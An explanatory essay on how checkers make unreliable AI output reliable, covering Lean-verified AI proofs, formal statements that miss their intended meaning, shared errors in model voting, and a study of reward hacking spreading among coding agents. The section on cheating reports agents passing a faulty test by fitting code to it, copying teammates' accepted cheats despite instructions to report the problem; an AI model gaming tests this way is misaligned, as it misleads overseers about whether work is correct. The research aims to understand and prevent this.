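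A perfect checker needs just one right answer, however many wrong ones surround it. The chance of getting at least one in n independent attempts is

success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64% after 20 attempts, 95% after 60 and 99.4% after 100. An unreliable model with a perfect checker can therefore deliver reliable answers, but slowly and expensively.

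Real checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. The table shows the probability that an accepted answer is right if the checker accepts every right answer and some share of the wrong ones. The 40% column roughly matches Panko's figure for people who check spreadsheets.

| Attempts that are right | 40% of wrong answers accepted | 1% accepted | 0.01% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 99% | 99.99% |
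| 5% | 12% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones, because wrong answers to hard problems far outnumber right ones and some of them pass the check. Making more attempts does not raise the share of accepted answers that are right, since it adds both right and wrong answers that pass.

### Machine-checked mathematics

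Mathematicians have a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. The AI proofs of 2026 mostly use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

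The kernel's check does not depend on where a proof came from. A model can make thousands of false starts, and a mistake in any of them does no harm unless it also gets past the kernel. Checking can also be fairly quick. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to write the solution in Lean and verify it.

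Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out that users can export proofs and check them independently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that two kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that the kernels are completely independent, but a false proof would have to exploit the same fault in every kernel that checked it.

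Some of these proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it. If each line were a step that had to be right, a writer with no checker would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of making no mistakes.

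The same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity that looks much like the determinant of a matrix, has no comparably short formula built from additions and multiplications.

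OpenAI's largest release of mathematics manuscripts shows how AI-written work fares with and without a checker. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and on 6 October published the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

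About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. These three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. That is a low rate for research on open problems, but it reflects only what came to light within a day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

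### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. Suppose somebody wanted to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd" in the code. Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number.

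OpenAI's release had subtler mismatches. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the manuscript's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One manuscript contains a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but somebody who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the checker had covered the whole result.

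The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the paper's. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the written one. Hansen still thought the code contained a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. In such a case the theorem is proved, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

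One dispute is over whether an AI-generated proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, establishes the right statement. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the proof could contain no errors and still not establish what the problem requires.

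Even with these problems, people have much less to check than before. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the 17 million lines and read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. Experts can also agree on a formal statement of a famous problem before anybody tries to solve it. But somebody has to do this work, and the Xena post notes that nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically for much of OpenAI's release.

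### Errors that models share

A vote has no equivalent of the kernel, so it depends on the voters making different mistakes. Suppose each copy of a model errs 1% of the time, and a tenth of those errors are common-cause failures, which affect every copy at once. Voting can remove most of the other errors, but the shared 0.1% remains.

| Copies voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if a tenth are shared |
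|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Going from three copies to seven makes the vote about 900 times as reliable in the middle column, but only about a fifth more reliable in the last. Voting therefore allows tasks about ten times as long as one copy could manage, and adding more copies can extend that very little.

At an error rate of about one in 1,000 replies, MAKER would have even odds of finishing its puzzle only if no more than about one in 1,500 of those errors were shared by every copy of the model. Meyerson and colleagues first tested for shared errors by running the same model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. This was weak evidence, because each run probably contained only about ten errors.

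The full puzzle was a better test. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. When the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often. Discarding those replies lowered the average error rate slightly, but the bigger benefit was that it removed many of the shared errors. A few moves remained unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

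Using different models does not guarantee different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The shared geometry mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment is further evidence that different models can make the same errors.

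Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one language model check another. If both models are prone to the same error, the checker will tend to accept wrong answers that contain it. A proof kernel or a calculator is a better checker because it works in a different way and is less likely to make the same errors.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Errors can also spread among agents while they work, if they can see what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report a task they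 could not complete as specified.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If three agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority of them will cheat about 1.4% of the time. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and each has a 94% chance, a majority will cheat about 99% of the time, so a vote among them would almost always choose the wrong program. MAKER avoids this danger because the calls that vote on a move can't see each other's answers.

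The cheat still spread when an AI model reviewed the code. The model approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The record also shows agents how to get past the faulty test, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

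In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

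Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents cannot easily target.

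Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. There is strong evidence here that agents can lose their independence when they share work, but the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

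The faulty test was an example of a bad checker. A system that keeps trying until something passes will eventually find a flaw in its checker if one is within reach. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of passing because of such a flaw. The chance of at least one such pass is about 1% after ten attempts and 63% after 1,000.

### Work without a cheap checker

Even in mathematics, a Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A proof checked in Lean may also be hard to read. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* includes the announcement of a talk on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. According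 to the announcement, OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version, but its write-up was not especially readable to human mathematicians.

When no program can judge the result, a person has to. For some of the research problems in OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, staff chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgement. That works for a few attempts but not for thousands. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and an expert needs a day to assess each attempt, finding one good answer takes about 20 working days on average. If the expert accepts every good answer but also 40% of the bad ones, only about 12% of the accepted answers will be good.

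In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, so the results may be weak evidence of how well AI could do the rest of a researcher's job. In their first tests of leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

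That result doesn't show that small errors accumulated, since an agent can also fail by choosing a poor question or misjudging what its evidence supports. Voting would not help much with either problem, because many copies of a model may share the same poor judgement. Software can easily check some parts of a research paper by rerunning the experiments, recalculating the statistics and confirming that the references exist. An engineer can use these checks to remove errors, leaving reviewers to decide whether the paper contains anything worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models and the software around them improve.
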